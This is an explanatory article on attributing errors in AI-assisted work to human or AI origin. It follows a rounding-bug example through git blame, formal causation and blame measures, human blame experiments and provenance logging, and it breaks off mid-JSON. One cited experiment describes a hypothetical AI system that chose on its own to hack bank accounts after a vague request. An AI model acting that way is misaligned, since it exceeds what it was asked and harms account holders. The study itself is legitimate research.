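# Tracing errors to their human or AI origin in AI-assisted work

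## What it means to trace an error to its origin

Tracing an error to its origin means finding the step at which it entered the work and the person or AI system responsible for that step. Often both people and AI systems take part. For example, a person asks for a change to a program, one AI system writes it, another checks it, and a person accepts it. Any of them can introduce an error or miss one that is already there.

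Most methods for tracing errors come from software, where tools keep a history of every change. People there call errors bugs, or defects when counting or classifying them. AI has also taken over more of the work in software than in any other field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). The origin of an error can be unclear in other fields too. A doctor may sign a clinical note that a program drafted from a recording of the consultation, and a wrong dose in that note could come from the program, the doctor's edits, or something the patient misremembered.

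### How a change gets into a codebase

Programmers keep their code in a version-control system, usually Git, which stores each saved set of changes as a commit with an author's name, a date and a short message. To bring commits into the shared codebase, a contributor opens a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* page defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Automated tests run on the proposal, reviewers read the changed lines and comment, and someone with permission merges it. To find where a line came from, people usually start with `git blame`, which shows the commit and author that last modified each line of a file. That commit may not have introduced the error, because someone who only re-indented a line appears by default as its author. According to Git's documentation, the output also omits deleted or replaced lines, and following lines moved or copied from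 another file requires extra options (`-M` and `-C`).

### An example: the missing cents

The manager of an online shop asks for a 10% discount on each order but does not mention rounding. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits code with limited human steering, writes the feature. It rounds the discounted price of each line item to a whole cent before adding the items up. An AI reviewer, which checks proposed changes for faults, approves the pull request, and a developer merges it. Later, a second agent cleaning up the code moves the discount code to another file without changing what it does. Three weeks later, an accountant finds that the shop's takings are a few cents short.

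If a shop takes 10% off three items at $4.96 each and rounds each price separately, each item costs $4.464, which rounds to $4.46, and the total is $13.38. If the shop applies the discount to the whole order instead, $14.88 becomes $13.392, which rounds to $13.39, one cent more. With some other prices, rounding item by item gives the higher total. A user of the e-commerce platform Shopify described a real case in the forum thread *How does Shopify calculates total order amount*, where a 45% discount gave $35.65 when rounded item by item and $35.64 when taken off the subtotal.

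Shopify normally rounds item by item, so the agent in the example followed a convention that real shops use. The agent's code is wrong only because this shop's accounts round once per order. That makes the error's origin harder to identify than that of a simple slip, such as a mistyped variable, which is why this bug is the running example.

### Four events in the life of an error

An error's history begins with its introduction. Next come the missed chances, when someone or something checks the work and lets the error through, and then its discovery and repair. The rounding bug seems to have been introduced when the coding agent wrote the rounding code, though one could place the introduction earlier, in the manager's request. The missed chances include the AI review, the developer's decision to merge, whatever tests ran on the pull request, and arguably the clean-up, since the second agent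 had the faulty lines in front of it. The accountant discovered the bug, which has not yet been repaired.

Testers have long recorded some of these events separately. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's training syllabus for test managers, *CTAL TM Syllabus v3.0* (2024), describes recording the phases of work in which a defect was introduced, detected and removed. Costs are lowest when all three happen in the same phase, which the syllabus calls perfect phase containment. The rounding bug fell far short of this, because it arose during coding or earlier and the shop found it in live accounts.

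An error's discovery and repair tend to be better recorded than its introduction. In ISTQB's list of what goes into a defect report, the tracking tool often fills in the date, the name of the person who reported the problem, the phase of discovery and the history of the repair. The phase of introduction is an optional item for teams that want to assess their own process. In *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial case study, the engineer who fixed each defect was easy to identify because the company's issue tracker had a field for that name. Finding the engineer who had made the underlying error was "considerably harder in most cases", the study reports, because an error could arise and spread across several changes by several people. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reconstruct the chain of events from file histories and dependencies, and they treated its conclusions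 as candidates for a person to review.

Missed chances to catch an error are perhaps the worst documented. An approval on a pull request proves that somebody clicked "approve", but it is much weaker evidence that they read the code.

### Who introduced it, and who should have caught it

People often confuse who wrote an error with who should have caught it and who must deal with its consequences. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, separates these questions with a hypothetical case. A language model writes a division by zero into a university's enrolment software, and the developer skims the change and approves it. The program fails, and a student cannot enrol. Camargo says the model wrote the error, and the developer's review does not change that. But knowing who wrote it does not settle who should have noticed it, or who must now get the student enrolled.

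Who introduced an error and who should have caught it can be treated as separate questions because they need different evidence. An investigator can find where the error was introduced by comparing the code before and after each change. To say that someone should have caught it, the investigator also has to show that they had a duty to check for it and a realistic opportunity to do so. Camargo offers this as an argument and reports no data, but it applies directly to the rounding bug. The developer who merged the change did not write the rounding code. Whether that developer should have spotted the bug depends on facts outside the code history, such as whether reviewers at this shop are supposed to know how the accounts work.

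In practice, people are formally responsible for an error whether a human or an AI introduced it, which blurs the line between the two origins. According to research summarised in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), the terms of service of coding agents consistently assign legal responsibility for generated code to the human user, while developers feel less ownership of the code as agents become more autonomous. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) argues that AI reviewers can take over part of the judging but cannot bear responsibility, so developers remain accountable even as it becomes less clear who decided what.

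A company can reasonably hold the person who merged the code responsible for every bug in it, but recording bugs this way produces poor data on their origin, because every error counts as human whatever its cause. Recording each bug under whoever typed the line creates a different problem. If a manager left a decision unmade and a coding agent wrote the code anyway, the agent is blamed and the manager's omission is not counted.

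### Where the rounding bug could have come from

An investigator at the shop would have at least six candidates, and each points to a different remedy.

| Candidate | The case for it | What the shop would change |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | It left the rounding rule open | Require a rounding rule in every request that touches money |
| The context given to the coding agent | The rule existed in writing, but not where the agent could read it | Add the accounting rules to the agent's standing instructions |
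| The coding agent | It chose a rule and did not flag the choice | Instruct agents to ask about such gaps; add tests that compare order totals with the accounts |
| The AI reviewer | It approved the change | Give the reviewer the accounting rules and measure what it misses |
| The developer who merged | No later check stood between the code and customers | Allow more time for review, or send payment code to someone who knows the accounts |
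| The clean-up agent | `git blame` shows its commit beside the faulty lines | Nothing in the agent; search further back in the history |

Only the request, the context and the coding agent could have introduced the error. The AI reviewer and the developer missed chances to catch it. The clean-up agent is mostly a false lead, but an easy one to follow, because plain `git blame` on the new file shows only that agent's commit. With the `-C` option, Git can trace the moved lines back to the coding agent's commit, but it can't trace them to the manager's request because the request is not a line of code.

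Developers' accounts lend some support to several of these candidates. In interviews for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 19 of 20 participants described AI tools producing valid-looking code with subtle bugs that simple inspection tends to miss. Eight said that learning to convey requirements to the tools takes effort, and five said that it is difficult to supply enough consistent context from one conversation to the next. These are the perceptions of a small group and don't show how often each problem occurs, but they make it implausible that "the AI wrote it" is usually a complete explanation of an error.

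Picking the wrong origin can let the error recur. If the shop trusts the first `git blame` result and bars agents from doing clean-ups, the manager's next request for a price change, such as a loyalty rebate, will again leave out the rounding rule. The agent or person who implements it will again have to guess.

The shop could act on several rows of the table together, and that may well be the best way to prevent errors. But a tally of human and AI errors needs a rule for assigning each error to one category or splitting it between them, and that rule depends on a definition of cause.

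### Errors that escape

An escape, such as the rounding bug, is an error that passes every check before release or sign-off and is found only afterwards. The escape rate is the number of escapes divided by all known errors introduced in the same work. Suppose a team knows of 50 errors in a month's code, of which tests and reviewers caught 40 before release and customers found 10. The escape rate is 10/50, or 20%.

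Testers often report the complement of the escape rate, the defect detection percentage. ISTQB's *Glossary 3.2 GA Release Notes* define this as the number of defects found by one level of testing, divided by the number found by that level and by any means afterwards. If all the checks before release count as one level, the team in the example scores 40/50, or 80%, and its escape rate is the remaining 20%.

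The word "known" matters in the definition because nobody can know the total number of defects in a program. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017) makes this point and uses the 769 different defects that tools, reviews and tests together found as a stand-in for the total. An escape rate is therefore provisional, which is one of the reasons it is hard to compute for mixed human and AI work. If the example team's customers report five more old bugs next month, the rate for the same code rises to 15/55, or 27%.

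A low escape rate does not necessarily mean that a contributor makes few errors, because the rate depends at least as much on the checks as on the contributor. Someone who introduces many errors has an escape rate of zero if reviewers catch them all.

### Why attribution matters

The most immediate use of tracing an error is deciding which step to fix. ISTQB recommends finding the phases in which most defects arise and aiming prevention there. Knowing where an error could have been caught is also useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a review of past incidents on claude.ai to see whether the company's automated reviewer, which now reads every proposed change, would have prevented them. It would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those incidents before release. That is a good argument for adding the reviewer, but it doesn't show why the bugs were introduced or what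 would have stopped the other two thirds.

Attribution can also help show whether AI work needs more checking than human work. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by the time of writing in 2026, though not all staff agreed. The company could test these informed opinions by counting bugs by origin, if it could tell whether Claude or a person introduced each one.

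It is unclear whether human checking is keeping up with the work that people delegate. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it.

Bodkin and colleagues studied human review in open-source AI projects, using between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. Human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. The share of pull requests that got any human review changed much less. It stayed near 80% for those with no sign of AI use and was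 typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs, though this gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor. For accounts that submit automated changes in bulk, the share reviewed by a human dropped below 30% in the full data.

Bodkin and colleagues cautiously interpret the fall in comments as a sign of reduced attention, which seems the most likely explanation. But reviewers would also leave fewer comments if the code were cleaner, or if an AI reviewer had already removed the obvious faults. Comment counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Sorting escaped errors by who introduced them and what review they had would come much closer to doing so.

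Few figures exist on how often AI-introduced errors escape human review, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this rate among the things that remain unclear. The paper proposes that AI companies sample AI-generated output and record what kind of human review each item had, what defects it contained, how severe they were and when they were found. Chan and colleagues expect this to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a defect. Another is that much of the output will be partly human-written and partly AI-generated, so an organisation may have to build a system to track which portion is which.

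## Choosing a definition of cause

The simplest definition of cause comes from the law, where an event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. To apply this test to the rounding bug, an investigator changes one fact at a time and asks whether the order of three $4.96 items would still have come to $13.38 instead of $13.39.

If the coding agent had rounded once per order, the total would have been right, so the agent's choice is a but-for cause. So is the manager's silence about rounding, assuming that the agent would have followed a stated rule. The AI reviewer's approval and the developer's merge are also but-for causes if a rejection would have led to a fix. The clean-up agent's move of the code is not, because the total would have been the same if the code had stayed in its old file. The but-for test does better here than plain `git blame`, which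 attributes moved lines to whoever moved them.

Which causes the test returns depends on the outcome the investigator is trying to explain. The reviewer and the developer acted after the agent had written the faulty line, so they did not cause it to be in the proposed change, but they did help cause the shortfall in the accounts. An investigator asking who introduced an error should therefore take the faulty line as the outcome, not the later damage. Even then, the test can return several causes. For the rounding bug, it returns both the manager's request and the agent's choice, without ranking them. Similarly, when one commit introduces a fault that stays harmless until a later commit triggers it, the test returns both commits as causes because the failure depends on both.

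### When either error would have been enough

Suppose a developer had earlier written the code that adds up each order, and this code also rounds every line to a whole cent before adding. If the shop removes only the agent's rounding, the developer's code still rounds three prices of $4.464 to $4.46 each, and the total is still $13.38. Removing only the developer's rounding gives the same total. Neither rounding step is therefore a but-for cause of the wrong total, even though removing both would correct it.

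Philosophers call this overdetermination. It could well be common in work done by both people and AI, because an agent that imitates the code around it will tend to repeat that code's mistakes. A team that relied on the but-for test would record that such a bug had no cause in the code.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of one particular event, that handles such cases. It starts from a model of the situation, in which exogenous variables represent background conditions that the model does not explain. Every other variable is endogenous and has a structural equation that determines its value from the values of the others. The analyst works out what would have happened if something had been different by replacing one variable's equation with a chosen value and recalculating the variables that depend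 on it.

Modeling the double rounding takes three endogenous variables. *A* is 1 if the agent's code rounds each line, *D* is 1 if the developer's code does, and *T* is 1 if the total is wrong. The equation for the total is *T* = max(*A*, *D*), so either rounding alone is enough to make the total wrong. In the actual situation, all three variables equal 1.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out three conditions that a cause must meet:

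- AC1: the candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: some change to the candidate would have removed the outcome, given certain permitted assumptions about the other variables.
- AC3: the candidate contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

Under AC3, an investigator cannot name "the agent rounded each line and wrote a long commit message" as the cause. AC2 is the difficult condition. It has three versions, which permit different assumptions.

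In the original 2001 version, the analyst may give other variables values they did not actually have. To test the agent's code, the analyst assumes that the developer's code does not round (*D* = 0). The total is then wrong if *A* = 1 and right if *A* = 0, so the agent's rounding is a cause. The developer's rounding is a cause by the same argument. To limit this freedom, a further clause requires that the outcome still occur under the assumed values when the candidate cause keeps its actual value, even if the analyst resets any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

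That clause turned out to be too weak. Halpern describes a prisoner whom either of two gunmen, B and C, could kill. Only B needs A to load the gun first. A loads the gun, but B never fires, and C kills the prisoner. Under the original version, A's loading counts as a cause because the analyst may suppose that B fired and C did not. The 2005 update rules this out by requiring the outcome to occur even when the analyst makes only some of the assumed changes.

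Halpern's 2015 modification is stricter and simpler. The analyst may hold other variables only at their actual values. With *D* held at 1, changing *A* to 0 leaves the total wrong, so the agent's rounding is not a cause by itself. The two roundings together are a cause, and each is part of it. This answer is more useful to someone repairing the code, since the shop has to change both roundings.

The answer changes again if the model includes the order in which the code runs. The agent's code runs first, so the developer's code has no fraction of a cent left to remove. An analyst can add a variable for whether the developer's code removes a fraction, which it does not. If the analyst holds that variable at its actual value and takes away the agent's rounding, the total comes out right. In this model, the agent's rounding is a cause by itself, and the developer's rounding is not part of any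 cause.

Halpern's own example has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Most people call only Suzy's throw the cause, and the model gives the same answer once it includes a variable for whose rock hit. Halpern regards this dependence on the choice of variables as a strength, because the variables reflect what the analyst cares about. He also writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that one can at most show that a definition is useful.

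For an error log, the definition's dependence on the choice of variables is a drawback. Two investigators could apply the definition correctly to the same code and disagree about whether the developer contributed at all, so they would need to agree on the variables beforehand.

Omissions raise a different problem. The shop's owner never looked at the pull request, and the total would have been right if the owner had looked and objected. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) added a theory of what normally happens, because structural equations alone gave some answers that clash with most people's intuitions. In the version Halpern later developed with Hitchcock, a hypothetical situation supports a causal claim only if it is at least as normal as what really happened. It is normal for a reviewer to check the arithmetic in payment code, but not for an owner to read every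 pull request. But that is a judgement about people's duties, which an investigator won't find in the code history.

Some tools already use the definition. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing failures among several AI agents, applies the 2015 version to logged messages. It gives an omission its own variable if someone had a duty to act, such as a duty to send a halt command. Before it reports a result, it replays the run with the suspected cause changed. Deciding actual causation is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method is fast on every large case, so the system analyzes an incident one slice at a time.

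### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Under the definitions so far, something either is a cause or is not. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, uses the original version of AC2 to define degrees of responsibility. A cause has responsibility 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on that cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6.

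In the simple model of the double rounding, the developer's code and the agent's code each become decisive after one change, which is removing the other's rounding. Each therefore has responsibility 1/2. If a third piece of code also rounded each line, each of the three would have responsibility 1/3.

These numbers can't be used as human and AI shares of a bug, because they need not add up to 1. In the original rounding bug, the total would have been right if the manager had stated the rule or the agent had guessed correctly. The omission and the wrong guess are each but-for causes with responsibility 1, so the sum is 2. The eleven voters' responsibilities add up to 11/6. In the model with the running order, the developer's code scores 0 and the agent's scores 1. But the agent's code gets that 1 only if the analyst allows a situation in which the developer's code leaves the fractions alone,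 although it is written to round them. If the analyst rules out such impossible situations, the agent's score drops to 1/2, and so does the total.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately because responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Their degree of blame is an action's average responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. Suppose the developer who merged the rounding bug thought there was a 10% chance that the accounts rounded once per order. Merging would carry responsibility 1 for a wrong total in that situation and 0 otherwise, so the degree of blame is 0.1. For a developer who knew the accounting rule and understood the code, it would be 1.

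Blame in this sense depends on what a person believes, so it can differ completely from their actual responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a firing squad in which only one rifle has a live bullet. A marksman who wrongly believes that the bullet is in his rifle has a degree of blame of 1 relative to his own beliefs, but a degree of responsibility of 0. Courts avoid this problem by asking what someone should have known. Chockler and Halpern's example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Relative to what the doctor knew, the blame is 0, but a lawyer could argue that the risk was in the literature and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure.

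### Blame compared with an alternative

A software team deciding whether to keep using a coding agent wants to compare it with an alternative. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) includes that comparison in its framework. It uses structural causal models, which combine structural equations with a probability distribution over background conditions such as task difficulty. The model therefore gives an error rate as well as an answer for a single case. To analyze a past case, the analyst keeps only the background conditions that fit what happened, changes an action and recalculates.

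An action *a* is blameworthy for an unwanted outcome, relative to a reference action *a*′, to the extent that it makes the outcome more likely:

δ(*a*, *a*′) = max{0, P(outcome under *a*) − P(outcome under *a*′)}

Suppose that 12% of a coding agent's changes to payment code contain an error. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much the result depends on the alternative chosen for comparison.

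| Alternative to current practice | Error rate | Blameworthiness of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| A developer writes the code without AI | 8% | 4 percentage points |
| The agent gets the accounting rules in its prompt | 5% | 7 percentage points |
| A careful reviewer who knows the accounts checks the agent's work | 3% | 9 percentage points |
| A rushed contractor writes the code without AI | 15% | 0 |

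The agent's work is the same in every row. A vendor could choose the contractor as the reference and report no blame, while a critic could choose the careful reviewer and report nine points, and both would have calculated correctly. Such a figure means little unless it is reported with the alternative used for comparison, which should be something the organisation could really have done.

Qi and colleagues also allow δ to be multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the expected cost of a decision under each action, so an AI system that saves a lot of money receives less blame for the same errors. They do not specify a formula for this factor. It is better to leave the factor out when measuring errors, because it mixes how often the work goes wrong with whether the savings were worth it.

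Applying the framework to a single error means checking whether the error would also have happened without AI. Qi and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, using a weaker image model as the AI and a stronger one as the doctor. The weaker model decided the cases it was confident about and referred the rest to the stronger one. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.896 for the stronger model alone to 0.831 for the simulated team. Qi and colleagues treat that drop as the degree of blameworthiness for bringing in the AI.

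The team made 158 errors. The stand-in doctor alone would have avoided 73 of them, and Qi and colleagues hold the AI and the designers of the flagging mechanism responsible for those. The doctor alone would also have made the other 85. Qi and colleagues hold the human responsible for the 2 of these that the AI had flagged. They hold the AI and the designers responsible for the 83 it had not flagged, because in their view a responsible AI system should always consider asking for help.

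Under this rule, the AI side is responsible for 156 of the 158 errors. A but-for test, which counts only the errors that would not have happened without the use of AI, attributes 73 (46%) to it. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem odd to hold the AI responsible where flagging would have changed nothing. The rule makes sense as a standard of conduct, but using it to count the errors that AI use produced would more than double the true figure.

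In Qi and colleagues' other case study, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. The combined grades scored 0.478 for agreement with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they report a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. The alternative in this calculation is implicitly flawless grading, which a pair of humans would also be unlikely to achieve.

### The effect of AI use and the cause of one error

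Whether AI use raises the error rate is a different question from whether it caused a given error. A company can answer the first question by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. If 12% of the AI tasks and 8% of the others contain an error, then, allowing for chance, AI use raises the number of tasks with errors by four per hundred. But the company can't tell from the trial which errors AI caused, or even how many of the errors in the AI group would have been absent without AI.

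Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much such data can show. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both did occur. Here it is the share of the errors in the AI group that AI use caused, in the but-for sense. Writing *p*₁ for the error rate with AI and *p*₀ for the rate without, random assignment gives these limits:

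max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁

With 12% and 8%, the lower limit is 0.04/0.12, or one third. The upper limit is 0.12/0.12, or 100%.

The range is so wide because different effects of AI use can produce the same trial results. For example, 120 of 1,000 tasks might go wrong with AI, while 80 would go wrong without it. If the same 80 tasks go wrong either way and AI use spoils 40 more, it caused 40 of the 120 errors, or one third. If AI use instead rescues all 80 of those tasks and spoils 120 others, it caused all 120 errors.

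If AI use never prevents an error, the share is exactly one third. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It may be reasonable for a poison, but it is hard to believe for a coding agent, which surely avoids some slips that a tired developer would make. The share is therefore probably above one third, but we can't tell from the trial by how much.

Courts have often used a doubling of risk as the threshold for legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. In the example the relative risk is only 1.5, so it remains unclear whether AI use more likely than not caused any given error. If errors instead fell from 8% to 6% with AI, the lower limit on the probability of necessity would be 0 and the upper limit would still be 100%, so a lower error rate does not prove that AI use caused none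 of the remaining errors.

Data from ordinary work can narrow the range. Tian and Pearl demonstrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug, and the same reasoning applies to code. Suppose that developers at the company choose when to use AI. They do 500 tasks with AI and make errors in 30, and they do another 500 by hand and make errors in 70. The trial showed that about 80 of 1,000 such tasks would go wrong if nobody used AI. The 70 errors made by hand are part of that 80, so at most 10 of the tasks done with AI would have gone wrong by hand. AI use therefore caused at least 20 of the 30 errors. The error rate was still lower with AI because the developers gave it the easier tasks. The calculation assumes that the trial covered the same kind of work.

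Even partial knowledge of how the variables influence one another can tighten the limits further, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows.

None of this depends on who typed the faulty line. Even if the agent wrote all 120 errors in its group, as few as 40 may be there because the company used one. The rounding bug could easily be among the other 80, since a developer given the same vague request might also have rounded item by item, as Shopify does.

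### How people divide causes between humans and AI

People in incident reviews usually name a cause without using a formal model. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how people make these judgments. Participants from the UK and the US read about a bank hack and rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and foreseeability. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution, which is close to a but-for question.

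In the first experiment, a user asked an AI system to "generate money quickly" and the system decided on its own to hack bank accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI's causality at 80 on average and the user's at 42. In the second experiment, some participants read that the user had ordered the hack. They rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62. Yet their estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the user (24) and without the AI (22) did not differ significantly.

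Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI system ordered a person to hack the bank and the person obeyed. Participants still rated the human as more causal, by over 25 points. When both parties knowingly took part, participants rated the human as more causal whether the human gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system that follows instructions as lacking autonomy.

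The description of the AI also affected how much causality readers assigned to the user. In the version where the AI chose to hack the bank, the user's causality rating was 51. A separate group read the same story, with the same user request, but with the AI split into a language model that planned and a tool that acted. That group gave the user a rating of 25.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, also set in a bank, with 1,801 participants in total. A two-member team had mishandled loan applications, and the story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100. They assigned the human roughly 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI system than when it was a human colleague. They did so even when asked to imagine being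 that human, and as much for a harmless filing error as for falsified records. In the study that measured it, the belief that AI has less autonomy accounted for somewhat less than half of the effect.

These results seem to conflict with Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, where the AI took most of the blame, probably because the story in that experiment made clear who had chosen the illegal act. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found across three studies with 628 participants that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. So people seem to blame the norm-breaker when they can identify one, and to lean towards blaming the human when the story leaves it unclear who was at fault or both parties share the fault. In mixed work, it is probably unclear who was at fault for most errors, at least at first. Incident reports that rely on general impressions may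 therefore overcount human causes.

The answer options on a form can also distort the result. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught 199 mock jurors the but-for test and related legal tests. They then asked the jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

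The AI's share of the blame often went partly to the victim or the user, rather than entirely to the company that deployed it. The victim, the user or both ended up with a noticeably larger share than before in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI. Part of that is arithmetic, since the remaining shares have to grow to fill 100%. But in 26 of 95 judgements, the victim or the user gained more than proportional growth would explain. One juror had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. A defect tracker that accepts only people's names as the origin of an error could shift blame in the same unpredictable way.

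Ordinary judgements of cause depart from the formal definitions because they reflect intentions, broken norms, freedom to act otherwise and closeness to the harm, as well as whether the outcome depended on an action. This happens even when no AI is involved. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants judged a case in which two people contributed one after the other to a death. They put the chance of death at 15% without the first person and 23% without the second, yet rated the second as more of a cause.

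The formal measures can still help predict people's judgments. According to the review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado had groups play a triangle-counting game, and Chockler and Halpern's measure was better than a simple counterfactual model at predicting how people assigned responsibility. But the players in such a game all have the same job. People's other considerations come in when the jobs differ, as they do for a manager, a coding agent and a reviewer.

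### Matching the definition to the purpose

A team that wants to prevent the next error should list all the but-for causes, because changing any one of them would have prevented this error. It can then compare realistic alternatives, as in the table above, and pick the one that removes the most errors for the effort. If the but-for test finds nothing, as with the double rounding, the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition can identify the smallest set of things to change together. Degrees of responsibility are little help here, since fixing a piece of code with responsibility 1/2 leaves the total just as wrong.

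For measurement, agreement between the people applying a definition matters more than whether the definition handles every puzzle. Studies of the effect of adopting AI should use random assignment and report the range for the probability of necessity alongside the difference in error rates. A tally of errors by origin needs a fixed outcome, such as the faulty line entering the proposed change, and a fixed list of candidate causes that includes the AI system. The person filling it in should answer a concrete question, such as "Would this line have been right if the request had stated the rounding rule?", because people asked "Who caused this?" are prone to the leanings that the experiments found. When a person's omission and an agent's guess were both necessary for the error, it should be recorded as mixed origin.

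Accountability depends on what people knew and what they had a duty to know. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for this knowledge if the organisation calculates it from what the person should have known. They deliberately leave out intentions and the person's other options, so the degree of blame isn't enough on its own to determine accountability. In Camargo's enrolment case, an attentive reader would have seen the division by zero, so the developer's degree of blame is high by that standard. The developer who merged the rounding bug has a high degree of blame only if the shop expected its reviewers to know the accounting rule.

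## Recording who wrote what as the work is done

An investigator needs the request and a list of what the coding agent had read to judge whether the rounding line would have been right if the request had stated the rule. Neither is in the finished code, but both are in a provenance record, which is a log kept during the work that shows which contributor produced each part, when, and from what input.

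A full record also lets the shop test its suspicion by giving the same model the same files and request, with the rounding rule added, and checking whether the line comes out right. Models can answer the same request differently each time, so the shop should run the request several times with the rule and several times without it. This works only while the vendor still offers that model.

### What to log

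For each change, a team that wants to trace errors later should keep:

- the text or code that each contributor produced, before anyone else altered it
- the contributor's identity, which for an AI system means the tool, the model and the model's exact version
- the instruction and the context that came with it, such as standing instructions and the files the agent opened
- later edits by people, stored separately from the draft they changed
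- the checks that ran and their results
- who approved the change, and which version of it they saw

Most software teams already keep the last two items, because the pull request holds the approvals and usually the test results. Git holds the code, but only as it stood at each commit. If a developer corrects an agent's draft before committing, the history contains only the corrected version. The instruction and the context usually stay in the coding tool's own files, if they survive at all.

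### Commit trailers

The simplest record is a trailer, a line such as `Co-authored-by:` at the end of a commit message. The Linux kernel project uses `Assisted-by:` for AI help, and its rules used to require the tool's name and model version. In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed a plain `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that model names advertise proprietary software and add little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, presented the change to other maintainers and noted that at least one was removing the tags. The project's *AI Coding Assistants* page now uses the short form.

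This makes errors harder to trace, because if a model version turns out to have a characteristic fault, nobody can search the kernel's history for the commits it helped write. The *CLAUDE.md* file of the emulator project QEMU still includes the version in its pattern, `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-6`. In the kernel discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed another variant, `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which at least records the stages of work where the AI system contributed.

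Even a detailed trailer covers the whole commit. If an agent wrote 40 lines and a developer wrote 10, the trailer doesn't show who wrote the faulty line. Some trailers also record who counts as the author legally, which may not be who wrote the code. The Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags* treats a person as the author of a function even if an AI tool drafted it, so long as the person selected, edited, reviewed and integrated it. That may be a sound rule for copyright, but the tag would mislead an investigator trying to find out who drafted the function. Researchers still use trailers to estimate how much code AI writes, because they are public and easy to use.

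### Line ranges in Agent Trace

*Agent Trace* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, is a draft standard for recording authorship line by line. Each record lists files, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the range of lines each conversation produced. Each range's contributor is labeled `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. The `mixed` label covers AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, while `unknown` means the origin cannot be determined. The record can also name the model and link to the conversation.

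A record for the rounding bug might look like this. The shop defined all the fields under `metadata`, since the standard has none for requests, checks or approvals.

```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "3f0c9a52-7b1e-4d86-9c47-5e2a8b6d1f90",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:12:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "7c1e9b04d2a85f3360be17c94fa2d68b05e3917a"
  },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/discounts.ts",
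    "conversations": [{
      "url": "urn:shop:session:1842",
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "vendor/model-20260901"
      },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 18,
        "end_line": 21,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5be0c2d7"
      }]
    }]
  }],
  "metadata": {
    "example.shop": {
      "request": "Take 10% off each order",
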